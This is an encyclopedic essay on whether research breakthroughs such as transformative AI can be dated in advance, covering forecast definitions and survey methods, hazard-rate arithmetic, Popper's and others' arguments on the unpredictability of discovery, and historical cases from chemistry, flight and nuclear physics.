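# Can research breakthroughs such as transformative AI be dated in advance?

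## What it means to date a research breakthrough

A dated prediction ties an event to a year or a range of years. Builders and shipping companies make such predictions every week. People also make them about things nobody yet knows how to do, such as running a power station on nuclear fusion. Transformative AI, meaning artificial intelligence that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution, is one of these things. No one can list the steps that remain before it exists, but forecasters regularly name a year for it. Whether anything could justify such a year depends partly on evidence about AI and partly on the older question of whether anyone can date a discovery before making it.

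An engineer can estimate when a bridge will open by adding up the time each step takes: surveying the ground, sinking the foundations, raising the piers, laying the deck and testing the load. Other crews have done each step before, so each has a known range of durations. The engineer may still be wrong by years, but only about how long familiar work takes. Nobody can estimate the date of a proof of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, in this way, because the remaining steps are unknown. Mathematicians have known of the conjecture since 1742 and still cannot say whether they lack one idea or ten, or whether a proof exists at all.

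The bridge is an engineering project because people know the principles and can list, cost and order the remaining steps. A proof of Goldbach's conjecture would be a breakthrough, a result that depends on an idea or method nobody yet has. The distinction has little to do with size, since a vast dam can be an engineering project and a two-page proof can be a breakthrough.

"Unprecedented" means only that nothing of the kind has happened before. A bridge with a record span is unprecedented, but building it is still an engineering project. Whether an event counts as unprecedented also depends on how one describes it. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, call artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI about as capable as people across most cognitive work) unprecedented, and conclude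 that historical analogies have limited value. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a post for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, considered the economic transition such AI might cause. He counted two transitions of that size in roughly 10,000 years, to farming and to industry, and thought it a mistake to dismiss another as unprecedented. Both descriptions are fair, but only the second gives a forecaster past cases to count.

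Most real programmes mix engineering with research. A company that trains a larger model by a known method can estimate how much the chips and electricity will cost and how long the work will take. If it also wants the model to learn a new skill from a handful of examples, and no known method achieves that, it has no similar basis for estimating when it will succeed. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked 2,778 AI researchers how much less AI progress there would have been over the previous decade with half as much of any one of five inputs. Respondents thought a smaller fall in computing costs would have reduced progress most, and less researcher effort or algorithmic progress least, but they thought halving any of the five would have had a substantial effect. So many answered 0% or 100% that Grace and colleagues suspect some misread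 the question.

Karnofsky and a few technical advisers listed the most crucial technical challenges on the way to transformative AI. Such a list differs from the bridge-builder's because an entry that amounts to "find a way to do this" has no known duration, and a discovery may add entries or remove half of them.

### The event

A date means little without a threshold, and the thresholds in use lie far apart. Karnofsky defined transformative AI by its effect: it sets off a transition at least comparable to the ones that farming and industry brought. Because that leaves much to judgement, he added three more concrete conditions, any one of which would do:

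- AI that could perform, unaided, all the necessary functions of human scientists in developing a technology that then drives such a transition.
- AI that could do the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs, or over half of its wages, at about the cost of human labour.
- A technology that is itself AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, and that becomes the main driver of such a transition.

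*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that the meaning of "comparable to the industrial revolution" is still far from obvious. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, tried to clarify the scale by charting six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. On those charts, the industrial revolution had a far larger effect than the Black Death and both world wars. In his experience, most readers had pictured something much smaller, closer to the "fourth industrial revolution" of popular discussion.

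AGI has no agreed threshold either. Sarma and colleagues use the term mainly for systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) sets a much higher threshold, requiring a commercially available system to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, considered AGI already achieved. His much lower threshold was an AI agent that creates a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars, and he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

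In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Huang said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man specified a definition or a test. According to The Hornet, a newsletter for business leaders, Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Researchers disagree about whether AGI has arrived. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes a poll of 103 researchers in which 22.3% said AGI already exists, on a definition that requires performance at the level of a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks.

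"High-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) sounds more technical but has the same problem. Under an older definition, quoted by Karnofsky, a system qualifies if it is no worse than an ordinary person at most occupations. Grace and colleagues require machines, working without human help, to beat people on both quality and cost at *every* task, and they told respondents to judge feasibility and ignore adoption. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) uses HLMI to abbreviate both "human-level" and "high-level" machine intelligence. Sarma and colleagues confuse the two definitions at one point, presenting respondents' answers about the harder one as answers about the older, easier one.

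Changing the threshold can move the date by decades. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) summarises the newest round of the survey run by Grace and colleagues. The forecast probability reaches 50% in 2042 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and in 2098 for the automation of every occupation, although the two sound like nearly the same event.

Forecasts differ partly because forecasters have different stages in mind. Sarma and colleagues separate the first existence of a capability, its deployment in widely used products, and the onset of measurable effects on society. When American factories electrified, sector-wide productivity gains trailed adoption by two to four decades. Software spreads faster, so the lag for AI may be much shorter, but a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 can both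 be right. The order of the milestones also depends on which stage a forecaster is dating. Karnofsky intended transformative AI as a less restrictive term than AGI, so that a system with a few outstanding abilities could qualify before AGI arrives. But if forecasters count it only once the transition shows up in the economy, transformative AI may come well after AGI.

### The date

A forecast of "2035" could mean the forecaster's most likely year (the mode), the year by which they think the event is 50% likely to have happened (the median), a deadline or a hope. The mode and median are nearly the same for a bridge's completion date, but a long tail of possible late dates makes the median later without changing the mode.

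*AI 2027*, a month-by-month story of runaway AI progress that a small forecasting group published in April 2025, shows how easily readers confuse a forecast's mode with its median. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland, a co-author, says that nearly everyone on the team saw the story's timing as at or close to the modal year. Their medians were later. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives 2028 for the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, and 2031 for Lifland. Several newspapers then compared the old mode with new medians and reported a postponement. Kokotajlo's median had moved to the end of 2030 by January 2026, but counting from 2027 overstates the delay by about a year because it compares a mode with a median.

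*AI 2027* was also an illustrative scenario, which differs from a forecast. Lifland says that a vague statement is more likely to come true, but a detailed one lets people work through specific hypotheses even if the particular sequence is improbable. A target differs from both because it states an intention. President Kennedy set one in 1961 when he committed the United States to a Moon landing before the end of the decade and put resources behind it. A target can be evidence about a date, since people work towards it, but whoever sets it need not think it will probably be met.

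The fullest way to date a breakthrough is with a probability distribution, which assigns a chance to every year. Few people have a full distribution in mind, so researchers build one from a few answers. Grace and colleagues took three pairs of a year and a probability from each respondent, fitted a smooth curve through them, and averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement. Choosing how to ask the question does too. The 50% point for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 34 years away when respondents gave probabilities for set years, but 17 years away when they gave years for set probabilities.

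Many dates are also conditional. Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", which rules out some causes of delay. The Forecasting Research Institute's condition is easier to miss. Its median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the institute's panel will agree that AGI exists. If that happens, the expert's median year is 2050, with a 75% chance by 2065. Read as one person's forecast, those figures put the overall chance at 40% by 2050 (half of 80%) and 60% by 2065, so the unconditional median falls between those years.

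A forecaster can also give the probability of a breakthrough by a deadline instead of naming a year. Karnofsky wrote that he had seen nothing that should give anyone confidence about timelines, but gave transformative AI a chance of "at least 10%" within 20 years.

### A worked case: 5% a year

The hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened already. It suits breakthroughs because someone who cannot list the remaining steps may still have a view of how likely the missing idea is to be found in a given year.

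If the rate stays at 5% a year, the chance that the event has not happened after *n* years is 0.95ⁿ, so the chance that it has happened is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. That reaches 50% when *n* = ln 0.5 / ln 0.95, or about 13.5 years. The same calculation for 10% and 90% gives about 2 and 45 years, the ends of the 80% interval.

| Year | Chance that the event falls in this year | Chance that it has happened by the end of this year |
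|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 4.8% | 9.8% |
| 10 | 3.2% | 40.1% |
| 14 | 2.6% | 51.2% |
| 20 | 1.9% | 64.2% |
| 45 | 0.5% | 90.1% |

The most likely single year is the first, because the event can happen in a later year only if it hasn't happened in an earlier one. A forecaster who reported the mode would therefore say "within a year" and be wrong 19 times in 20. The same forecaster, with the same belief, would say "in 13 or 14 years" if reporting the median and "in 20" if reporting the average wait. The interval is 43 years wide even though this forecaster has no doubt about the rate. Someone unsure whether the rate is 2.5% or 10% a year would be choosing between medians of about 27 and 7 years.

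The event also doesn't get closer as time passes. If ten years go by without a result and the forecaster still puts the chance at 5% a year, the median is again 13.5 years away. The forecast date has slipped by a decade even though the forecaster hasn't changed their mind. Those ten years hardly refute the forecast, because it implied a 60% chance of a decade without a result. For a bridge, the chance of opening in a given year stays near zero while crews sink the foundations and climbs steeply towards the end, so each year of work brings the opening about a year nearer.

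The probability of a breakthrough by a deadline also doesn't determine its median date, which depends on how the rate changes over time. Karnofsky's estimate was at least 10% within 20 years. If the probability were exactly 10% and the rate were constant, the rate would be about 0.5% a year and the median some 130 years away. He did not claim that the rate was constant, and the median would be much closer if the rate rose as more money and researchers entered the field.

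### What could support a date

A forecaster can defend a date with a mechanism, an account of what produces the event in terms of quantities that someone can measure and project. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites tentative extrapolations of recent trends suggesting that AI systems will automate months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. Such a date holds only if the trend continues and the level it reaches amounts to the capability in question. A forecaster can also use frequencies in past cases without explaining how the breakthrough will work, but people can dispute which cases are similar enough to include in the reference class. A third basis is the forecaster's own record. Sarma and colleagues observe that AI experts have no track record on AGI itself, and that accuracy on short-term questions does not guarantee accuracy on unprecedented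 ones. Grace and colleagues concede that no established methods exist for making these judgements well, which is why forecasters end up combining several noisy ones.

People hold five broad positions on how well a breakthrough can be dated in advance. The most sceptical say that future discoveries are unpredictable in principle, because anyone who could predict a new idea in enough detail would already have it. Milder sceptics accept that informed people can see a breakthrough coming but deny that they can say when. Those who rely on base rates accept that they do not know the mechanism, and set odds for each year from how often comparable research efforts have succeeded. Others think that measured trends, in computing power or in the length of the tasks that AI systems complete, point to a particular year. The most confident treat general AI as an engineering project whose principles are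 already known, with mostly scheduling and funding left to settle.

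## The view that future discoveries cannot be predicted in principle

Karl Popper, the Austrian-born philosopher of science, gave the best-known argument for this view in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). His target was historicism, by which he meant any theory that claims to find laws of historical development and to predict from them how history will go. Marxism was a leading example. Popper had worked out the book's main arguments by 1935, but thought they showed only that historicism was a poor method. In the preface he claimed that he had since refuted it on strictly logical grounds, in five steps:

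1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No one can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So no one can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. So historicism, which aims at such a theory, collapses.

In *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, McDonough (2021) illustrates the third step with Thomas Malthus, who predicted that population growth and finite resources would lead to mass starvation. Malthus could not have accounted for what people later learned about producing food, managing land and controlling population.

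Popper ruled out predictions about history only so far as new knowledge might affect the outcome. He accepted that an economist can predict what will follow if certain conditions hold, and his argument doesn't prevent anyone from estimating how many people will turn 65 next year. It does apply to a dated prediction of a breakthrough, because a breakthrough is itself growth in knowledge. Whether the argument rules out such predictions therefore depends almost entirely on its second step, the claim that the future growth of knowledge cannot be predicted, and the last three steps matter little here.

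Philosophers have disputed the argument ever since. Peter Urbach questioned Popper's arguments in a 1978 article, *Is Any of Popper's Arguments against Historicism Valid?* In *Predictability and the Growth of Knowledge* (2004), Eerik Lagerspetz defended Popper against some of his critics but held that the argument rests on a weak form of historicism. The argument's first step does look like a general claim about what drives history, a kind of claim Popper distrusted.

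Popper found the second step convincing in itself, because if knowledge grows, people cannot already know today what they will learn only tomorrow. *Can we predict the future course of history?*, an essay on the preface, gives the internet as an example: if someone in 1957 had clearly understood what it was and how it would work, it would have been part of the knowledge of 1957. Popper's account of science also suggests that discoveries cannot be predicted. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he held that a new theory has to go beyond existing knowledge, which takes a leap of imagination, and that no single method leads to it. If there were such a method, a forecaster could use it early, or at least estimate how long it would take.

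Popper admitted that this fell short of a proof. He gave the proof in *The Open Universe* (1982), where he argued that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. Suppose a machine tries to calculate today the result it will reach on Friday. If it succeeds, it already has the result today, and there is nothing left to find on Friday. If the calculation takes until Friday, the machine has predicted nothing. Popper applied the same reasoning to groups of interacting predictors and concluded that no society can predict its own future state of knowledge.

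The proof applies only to predicting one's own discoveries. A teacher can predict that a class will work out Pythagoras's theorem by Friday, because the teacher already knows it. Nobody is in the teacher's position when a discovery is new to everyone, so this limit on the proof makes little difference there.

### Describing the wheel

The moral philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated the argument in *After Virtue* (1981) with an example he credited to Popper. In the Old Stone Age, one person tells another that someone will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first struggles to describe a rim, spokes and a hub, then realizes that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because he has just invented it. Predicting an invention requires saying what it is, and for something like the wheel, that amounts to inventing it.

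The prediction in the story has a date, but the argument would be the same if the speaker had said "one day". It would not apply if he had predicted that within ten years someone would find an easier way to move a heavy load, because that prediction describes the problem without specifying the solution.

MacIntyre limited his claim to *radically* new concepts. Jules Verne wrote about flying machines before anyone built an aeroplane, but MacIntyre did not consider this a counterexample, because anyone familiar with birds and machines can combine the two ideas. He added that his claim was about predictions with rational grounds, and that Verne had merely foretold the aeroplane.

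These restrictions make the argument easier to defend, but they also exclude many discoveries from it. Goldbach's conjecture uses only concepts that mathematicians have had for centuries, so anyone can describe the event of someone proving it. The usual definitions of transformative AI, such as "a machine that can do the work of a human scientist", also combine familiar ideas, much as "flying machine" did. The method for achieving either may still depend on a radically new concept. In that case, the wheel argument rules out describing the method in advance, but not predicting that someone will find one.

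MacIntyre's second argument was meant to show that mathematics is unpredictable as a matter of logic. He imagined a computer program that uses the present state of mathematics, its history and the talents of living mathematicians to pick out some unproved statements that will be proved within ten years. He argued that such a program would need a procedure for telling provable statements from unprovable ones, and the logician Alonzo Church had shown that no such procedure exists for any system rich enough to express arithmetic.

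This argument fails. Church's theorem rules out a method that gives the right answer about *every* statement, but MacIntyre's program has to be right only about some. A forecaster who gives Goldbach's conjecture a 20% chance of being proved by 2050 doesn't claim to decide any statement. Any proof that people write out in ten years will also have a limited length, and a machine could in principle check every string of symbols up to that length. With 50 symbols and a formal proof of 1,000 characters, there would be 50¹⁰⁰⁰ strings, or about 10¹⁶⁹⁹. No one will ever carry out such a search, but only because it would take too long. A machine that found the proof would already have proved the statement, which is the same point as in the wheel argument.

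MacIntyre also conceded that a discovery nobody could have predicted may still be explainable afterwards, and that researchers have well-established explanations of why some types of discovery were more common in some periods than in others. This matters for dating breakthroughs because it means someone can study how often discoveries happen without knowing what the next one will be.

### Questions that no one can ask yet

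Nicholas Rescher argued in 2012 that the questions scientists will ask are unpredictable, as well as the answers they will find. He said that scientists could not have raised most of their current questions a generation earlier, because the concepts did not exist. The ancients did not know that a sword contains carbon, and they could not have understood the half-life of californium even if someone had told them about it.

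This makes it hard to list the remaining steps towards a breakthrough, because some may involve concepts that nobody has yet. Forecasters also can't estimate how much to allow for these unknown steps. Rescher contrasted knowledge with gold and oil. Geologists can estimate how much of either is still undiscovered because they know the extent of the Earth, but nobody knows the extent of what there is to know. Without a total, a forecaster can't tell what fraction of the work is done, and so can't convert past progress into time remaining.

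Researchers sometimes discover things that nobody had planned to look for. In Rescher's example, Louis Pasteur was studying chicken cholera when he accidentally inoculated some birds with a weak culture. They fell ill but recovered. When he later gave them a fresh culture strong enough to kill an ordinary chicken, they stayed healthy, and he began to investigate why. Even the most careful schedule for his original project would not have included that result.

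Rescher also described a trade-off between detail and security. Someone looking at a tree may estimate its height at around 25 feet, be quite sure that the estimate is within 5 feet, and be certain that the tree is between an inch and a hundred yards tall. The same trade-off applies to predictions of discoveries. A forecaster who gives a 60% chance of a cure for some disease by 2050, and a 50% chance that any such cure will be a vaccine, can give only a 30% chance of a vaccine by 2050. Specifying a narrower range of dates also makes a prediction less secure. If a result has a steady 5% chance of arriving each year, a forecaster can be much surer that it will arrive within 45 years than in any single year.

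The argument so far supports wide intervals. Rescher went further and claimed that the more important an innovation is, the less predictable it is. He claimed this partly because he counted unpredictability as a component of importance, which makes the claim partly true by definition. But a proof of Goldbach's conjecture would be important even though people have been expecting one for centuries.

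### Prediction and prophecy

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch made a related distinction between "prediction", a conclusion about the future that follows from a good explanation, and "prophecy", a claim to know what nobody can know yet. He pointed out that people in 1900 had never conceived of nuclear power or the internet, and so did not even consider them improbable.

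Others use the words "prophecy" and "prediction" differently. Peter Turchin, who builds mathematical models of historical change, calls any unconditional statement about the future a prophecy and reserves "scientific prediction" for the kind that tests a theory. In a 1948 lecture, Popper allowed long-range unconditional predictions, but only about systems that are isolated, stationary and recurrent. Astronomers can date an eclipse centuries ahead because the solar system comes close enough to meeting these conditions. Scientific research meets none of them, though bridge building is somewhat recurrent.

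Any flat statement that a breakthrough will arrive in 2040 is a prophecy by Turchin's definition. Deutsch's definition counts a date as prophecy only if it relies on knowledge that does not exist yet. His is more useful here because it leaves open whether a date could rest on other grounds.

Deutsch argued that probabilities do not solve the problem, because if future knowledge will shape the outcome, people do not yet know what the possible outcomes are, let alone how likely each one is. Scientific American's *The Limits of Scientific Prediction* makes the same case about new goods and services. Giving odds for a coin toss requires a complete list of results, heads and tails, but nobody can make such a list for inventions, because a new product may use a feature of an old one that no one had thought important. The article compares this to evolution, in which some early fish had lungs that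 happened to affect their buoyancy, and those lungs later evolved into swim bladders. Biologists can explain what caused this, but only in retrospect.

This objection is persuasive against listing future inventions, but less so against dating a single event that people can already describe. Either someone will have proved Goldbach's conjecture by the end of 2050 or no one will have, and these two outcomes cover every possible future, including those full of things no one can now imagine. A forecaster still has no long run of repeated trials to work from, as there would be for a coin, so the 20% in the earlier example may be poorly supported, but it is still meaningful.

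### Predicting that and predicting how

The main reply to Popper is that predicting *that* someone will solve a problem differs from predicting *how* they will solve it. At the start of the twentieth century, some people predicted television without knowing how to make a television set. Rescher himself saw no inherent difficulty in predicting that scientists will make a certain discovery, only in predicting its details.

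*Popper and the Course of History*, published by Mises Wire, mentions this reply but prefers a more direct one, that Popper's second step is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means whatever people will know later and do not know now, then nobody knows it now. Suppose a professor tells a class that they won't know some of the answers in an exam, because no one can know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to. The reason is undeniable, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. Similarly, Popper's definition cannot establish that anything unforeseen lies ahead. The article readily accepts that much does, but bases this on the evidence of history.

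To see how much of Popper's step is valid, let *p* be the statement that Goldbach's conjecture is true. Let K₀ mean "people know today that" and K₁ mean "people will know by 2050 that".

- From K₀(K₁ *p*) it follows that K₀ *p*. No one can know a falsehood, so whoever knows today that mathematicians will come to know *p* can infer today that *p* is true.
- From K₀(K₁ *p* or K₁ not-*p*) it does not follow that K₀ *p*. People can know that a question will be settled without knowing which way.

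Popper and MacIntyre showed that nobody can know in advance which particular way of doing something will work, but their arguments don't rule out knowing that engineers will find some way to do it. Similarly, on the eve of an election, everyone knows that the result will be out within days, though no one knows who will win.

### Where a date falls

"Someone will have proved it by 2050" is a prediction that something will happen, not how, so its logical form makes it a kind of prediction this view permits. But a forecaster also needs grounds for the date. The obvious ground is an estimate of the remaining work, which seems to require some knowledge of what that work consists of. Some defenders of historicism recognized this difficulty. Jordan (1963), in *Philosophy and Ideology*, records a Marxist proviso that the theory gives the direction of events but not their time, since it includes no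 claim to know the "velocity" of social processes.

A forecaster can sometimes predict when a result will arrive without knowing what it will be. A computer calculating the trillionth digit of pi can't display the digit in advance, but it can display the hours remaining, because the programmer knows the procedure and how many operations it takes.

The discovery of the next Mersenne prime, a prime of the form 2ⁿ − 1, can be dated only with probabilities. Volunteers' computers test one exponent *n* after another. Mathematicians conjecture that, on average, about 1.78 of these primes turn up each time the range of exponents doubles. If they are scattered at random at that rate, the chance of finding none in a doubling is e^−1.78, or about 17%. Anyone who knows how fast the computers are working can convert this into odds for each year without knowing which prime will come next. In Rescher's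 terms, this search resembles prospecting for oil.

A program could check the even numbers one by one, starting from 4, and stop at the first that is not the sum of two primes. Anyone who knew it would stop would know that Goldbach's conjecture is false, so in this case nobody can predict the date with certainty without already having made the discovery.

The history of chemistry shows how hard it can be to tell these situations apart. In 1871 Dmitri Mendeleev, who had arranged the known elements into a periodic table, published descriptions of several that no one had found. He expected one of them, which he placed below aluminium, to have an atomic weight of about 68 and a density of about 5.9 grams per cubic centimetre. He also expected chemists to find it with the spectroscope, an instrument that identifies elements by the light they give off. Paul-Émile Lecoq de Boisbaudran did so in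 1875. The element, gallium, has an atomic weight of 69.7 and a density of 5.9. Chemists found two more of the elements that Mendeleev had described in detail, scandium in 1879 and germanium in 1886.

Mendeleev had also left a gap below manganese, for an element with an atomic weight of about 100. Chemists searched for it for decades and wrongly claimed several times to have found it. Carlo Perrier and Emilio Segrè identified it in 1937, in a piece of molybdenum bombarded in a particle accelerator in California. The element, now called technetium, has no stable form, and almost none of it survives in the Earth's crust.

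No one in 1871 could have described the obstacle. Henri Becquerel discovered radioactivity in 1896, when uranium salts left a mark on wrapped photographic plates he had put away in a drawer. Chemists of Mendeleev's time thought that one element could not change into another, and they had no concept of an atom that decays. Asking them when people would learn to make unstable elements would have made no sense.

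Mendeleev specified gallium before anyone discovered it, and the remaining work was of a familiar kind, so a chemist in 1871 could reasonably have guessed that finding it would take a decade or two. The gap below manganese looked the same in the table, so the chemist could reasonably have made the same guess about it, but would have been wrong by half a century. The date of each discovery depended on whether it required a concept that nobody had yet, which a good description of the element did not reveal.

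### In principle and in practice

Lohse (2025), in *Social Emergence and Unpredictability*, distinguishes two kinds of unpredictability that people often confuse. An event is unpredictable in principle if the way the world is organised makes it impossible to predict. It is unpredictable in practice if people merely lack the knowledge or methods to predict it, however hard these are to get. Lohse rejects three arguments that social events are unpredictable in principle, based on the opacity of social systems, on chaos, and on a lack of connection between laws about individuals and laws about societies. Popper's argument is not among the three, so Lohse's rejection doesn't extend to it, but his distinction still applies to it.

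One of Lohse's examples, a model by the economist Thomas Schelling, is a useful comparison for discovery. Two types of agent live on a grid, and each wants to avoid having too many neighbours of the other type, say more than 70%. From a random start, the agents sort themselves into separate neighbourhoods. No formula gives the final pattern from the starting positions, so the only way to find it is to run the model step by step. Lohse still counts the pattern as predictable because a computer can run the steps much faster than real residents can move house.

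Predicting science in the same way, by simulating the scientists at high speed, would mean making their discoveries early, because a simulation detailed enough to show what they will find would have to find it first. The *content* of a discovery therefore does seem to be unpredictable in principle, at least for a society trying to predict its own. The date of technetium's discovery was not unpredictable in this sense. Chemists in 1871 missed it because they lacked facts about the atomic nucleus, which it was logically possible for them to have. Forecasters still face a practical problem, since they have to name the year before the missing facts are known and may not realize that any are missing.

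A general theory of how discoveries come about might help forecasters, but Sturm (2019), in *Scientific innovation*, argues that philosophers don't have one. He says that an innovation results from neither blind chance nor necessity, and that it involves at least a minimal use of reason which no existing theory of rationality explains. If discoveries came about by blind chance at a steady rate, that would justify the constant hazard rate in the 5% example. But discoveries that depend on people's choices, their funding and one another may not occur at a constant rate.

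Popper's argument therefore leaves dated predictions logically possible, but it means forecasters cannot support them in the most natural way, by listing the remaining steps. Whether they can support them in some other way is partly an empirical question. Rosenberg (1993), in *Scientific innovation and the limits of social scientific prediction*, holds that a claim should count as an addition to scientific knowledge only if its predictions hold up when tested. By that standard, someone who offers a method for dating breakthroughs has to show that it has worked on breakthroughs whose dates are now known.

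## The view that a breakthrough can be foreseen but not timed

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks technological breakthroughs can be foreseen but not timed. Similarly, a geologist who has mapped an active fault can be confident that it will cause another large earthquake without being able to say in which decade. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, argue that artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that outperforms people at almost every kind of thinking, would kill everyone, but they don't say when it will be built. In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, part of the book's online supplement, they distinguish easy calls from hard calls and count the date as a hard one.

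The reply to Popper distinguishes predicting *that* someone will solve a problem from predicting *how*. Predicting *when* is a further task, and Yudkowsky and Soares think that even people who correctly foresee a technology usually can't do it. MIRI likewise claims in *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?* that scientists and engineers have historically been far better at judging whether a technology is feasible than at predicting when a breakthrough will make it possible.

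### Why the signs might stay unclear

Yudkowsky made the fullest case for this view in 2017, when he argued that there would be no fire alarm for AGI. He started from an experiment, published in 1968, in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while the room filled with smoke. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky concluded that people hold back mainly because they fear looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but it gets people out of the building because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He expected no such alarm for AGI before AGI itself exists, because people could dispute every earlier sign.

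Part of Yudkowsky's reasoning was that experts who call something decades away may only mean that they can't see how to do it, and that feels much the same whether someone else will manage it in two years or in fifty. The date also depends on the few people who know most, so even a good researcher outside the leading project may be judging from old ideas. Researchers also tend to judge difficulty by the tools they have. Yudkowsky asked on Twitter how far back one would have to go before a single computer science graduate today could do in a week anything the whole research community could do then with neural networks. The most common answer was five years.

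Successes are hard to interpret too. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, Yudkowsky thought people learned less about progress towards AGI than about chess, which turned out not to need general intelligence. He took AlphaGo, the program that beat leading players at Go, more seriously because its methods were more general. But we haven't seen other civilisations develop AI, so nobody knows how many years usually pass between a computer's victory at Go and AGI.

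MIRI gives two more reasons why a breakthrough is hard to time. Twenty years ago, sceptics could list things AI couldn't do, such as translation, programming and recognising images. AI systems now do all of these, and MIRI thinks the remaining gap consists mostly of "intangibles", which makes it hard to tell how fast the gap is closing. MIRI also expects thresholds. Chimpanzees and humans have broadly similar brains but have achieved very different things, so a modest improvement in AI might have a huge effect without any sign of it in earlier progress.

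Yudkowsky also questioned how much the confident sceptics knew. At a conference where most of a panel of well-known researchers agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked the panel to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One named Winograd schemas, sentences in which a reader needs common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. Programs then scored 50% to 60%, and the panellist was confident that none would reach 80% or 90% in that time. Within months a paper reported about 70%. The prediction still stood when Yudkowsky wrote, but he thought people who found the two-year question so hard had no basis for confidence about decades.

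Yudkowsky's inference doesn't quite follow, because someone can be more confident that AGI is far off than that any one of the abilities it requires is far off. Suppose that AGI requires 20 separate abilities and that each has an 80% chance of arriving within ten years. If they arrive independently, the chance of having all 20 by then is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. The inference is stronger if a single general method can produce many of the abilities at once, which is closer to what happened with large language models.

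Events since 2017 fit part of this view. Researchers already disagree about whether AGI is here, so even its arrival may be disputable. But Yudkowsky also expected people to remain about as uncertain until very near that arrival, and expert opinion has already moved a long way. MIRI quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a well-known sceptic, as saying in October 2024 that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", with a long tail of later dates. Either AGI is near, or expert opinion can shift substantially on disputed evidence well before it arrives.

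### Four cases from flight and fission

In 1901, two years before the Wright brothers' first powered flight, Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that human flight was still far off, but sources differ on how far. MIRI gives the figure as fifty years, and the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* gives a thousand. In a speech to the Aéro Club de France in November 1908, reproduced in *Great Aviation Quotes*, Wilbur said he had told Orville that "men would not fly for 50 years", and that the shock of being so wrong had kept him from making predictions since. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright* has the same figure in slightly different words. The thousand comes from biographers, who place the remark on the journey home from that summer's gliding trials in North Carolina. Both versions are recollections, but the 1908 one is better evidence because it is Wilbur's own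 and dates from only seven years later.

The brothers' new glider had produced about a third of the lift they had calculated, and it sometimes turned the wrong way. Wilbur was ready to give up. His remark expressed discouragement more than a considered forecast, but it still supports Yudkowsky's point, since the person closest to success was judging the date by how hard the work felt. That autumn Orville built a small wind tunnel to check the published lift figures, which the brothers had begun to suspect were wrong.

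Yudkowsky and Soares pair this remark with a *New York Times* article, published about ten weeks before the first flight, which they describe as confidently asserting that flight would take a million years. The article is weaker evidence than the remark because its writer was fairly clearly making fun of inventors when comparing them with evolution and suggesting that they might need "from one million to ten million years".

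Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed hopes of atomic power in a speech in Leicester on 11 September 1933. Yudkowsky compares him to AI researchers who judge the future by how laborious their present methods are. What he said depends on the source:

- The London *Times*, as quoted in Backreaction's *Advent calendar 23* (2011), reported him as calling the bombardment of atoms a "very poor and inefficient way of producing energy", and anyone who looked to it for power as "talking moonshine".
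- *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), a report in the journal *Nature* that same week, has such expectations as "the merest moonshine", with no qualification.
- Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, quote a version limited to "the means at present at our disposal" and "our present knowledge".
- A. S. Eve's biography of 1939 has him saying that people could not control atomic energy to any commercially useful extent, and were "not likely ever to be able to do so".

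Rutherford was right in the limited version of his remark. Physicists were firing protons at lithium, and because only a tiny fraction hit a nucleus, the experiments used far more energy than they released. In Eve's version, he was wrong about whether anyone could harness atomic energy. The case is a good warning against judging a technology by today's tools, but it isn't an example of a failed attempt to date a breakthrough, because he gave no date in any of the four versions.

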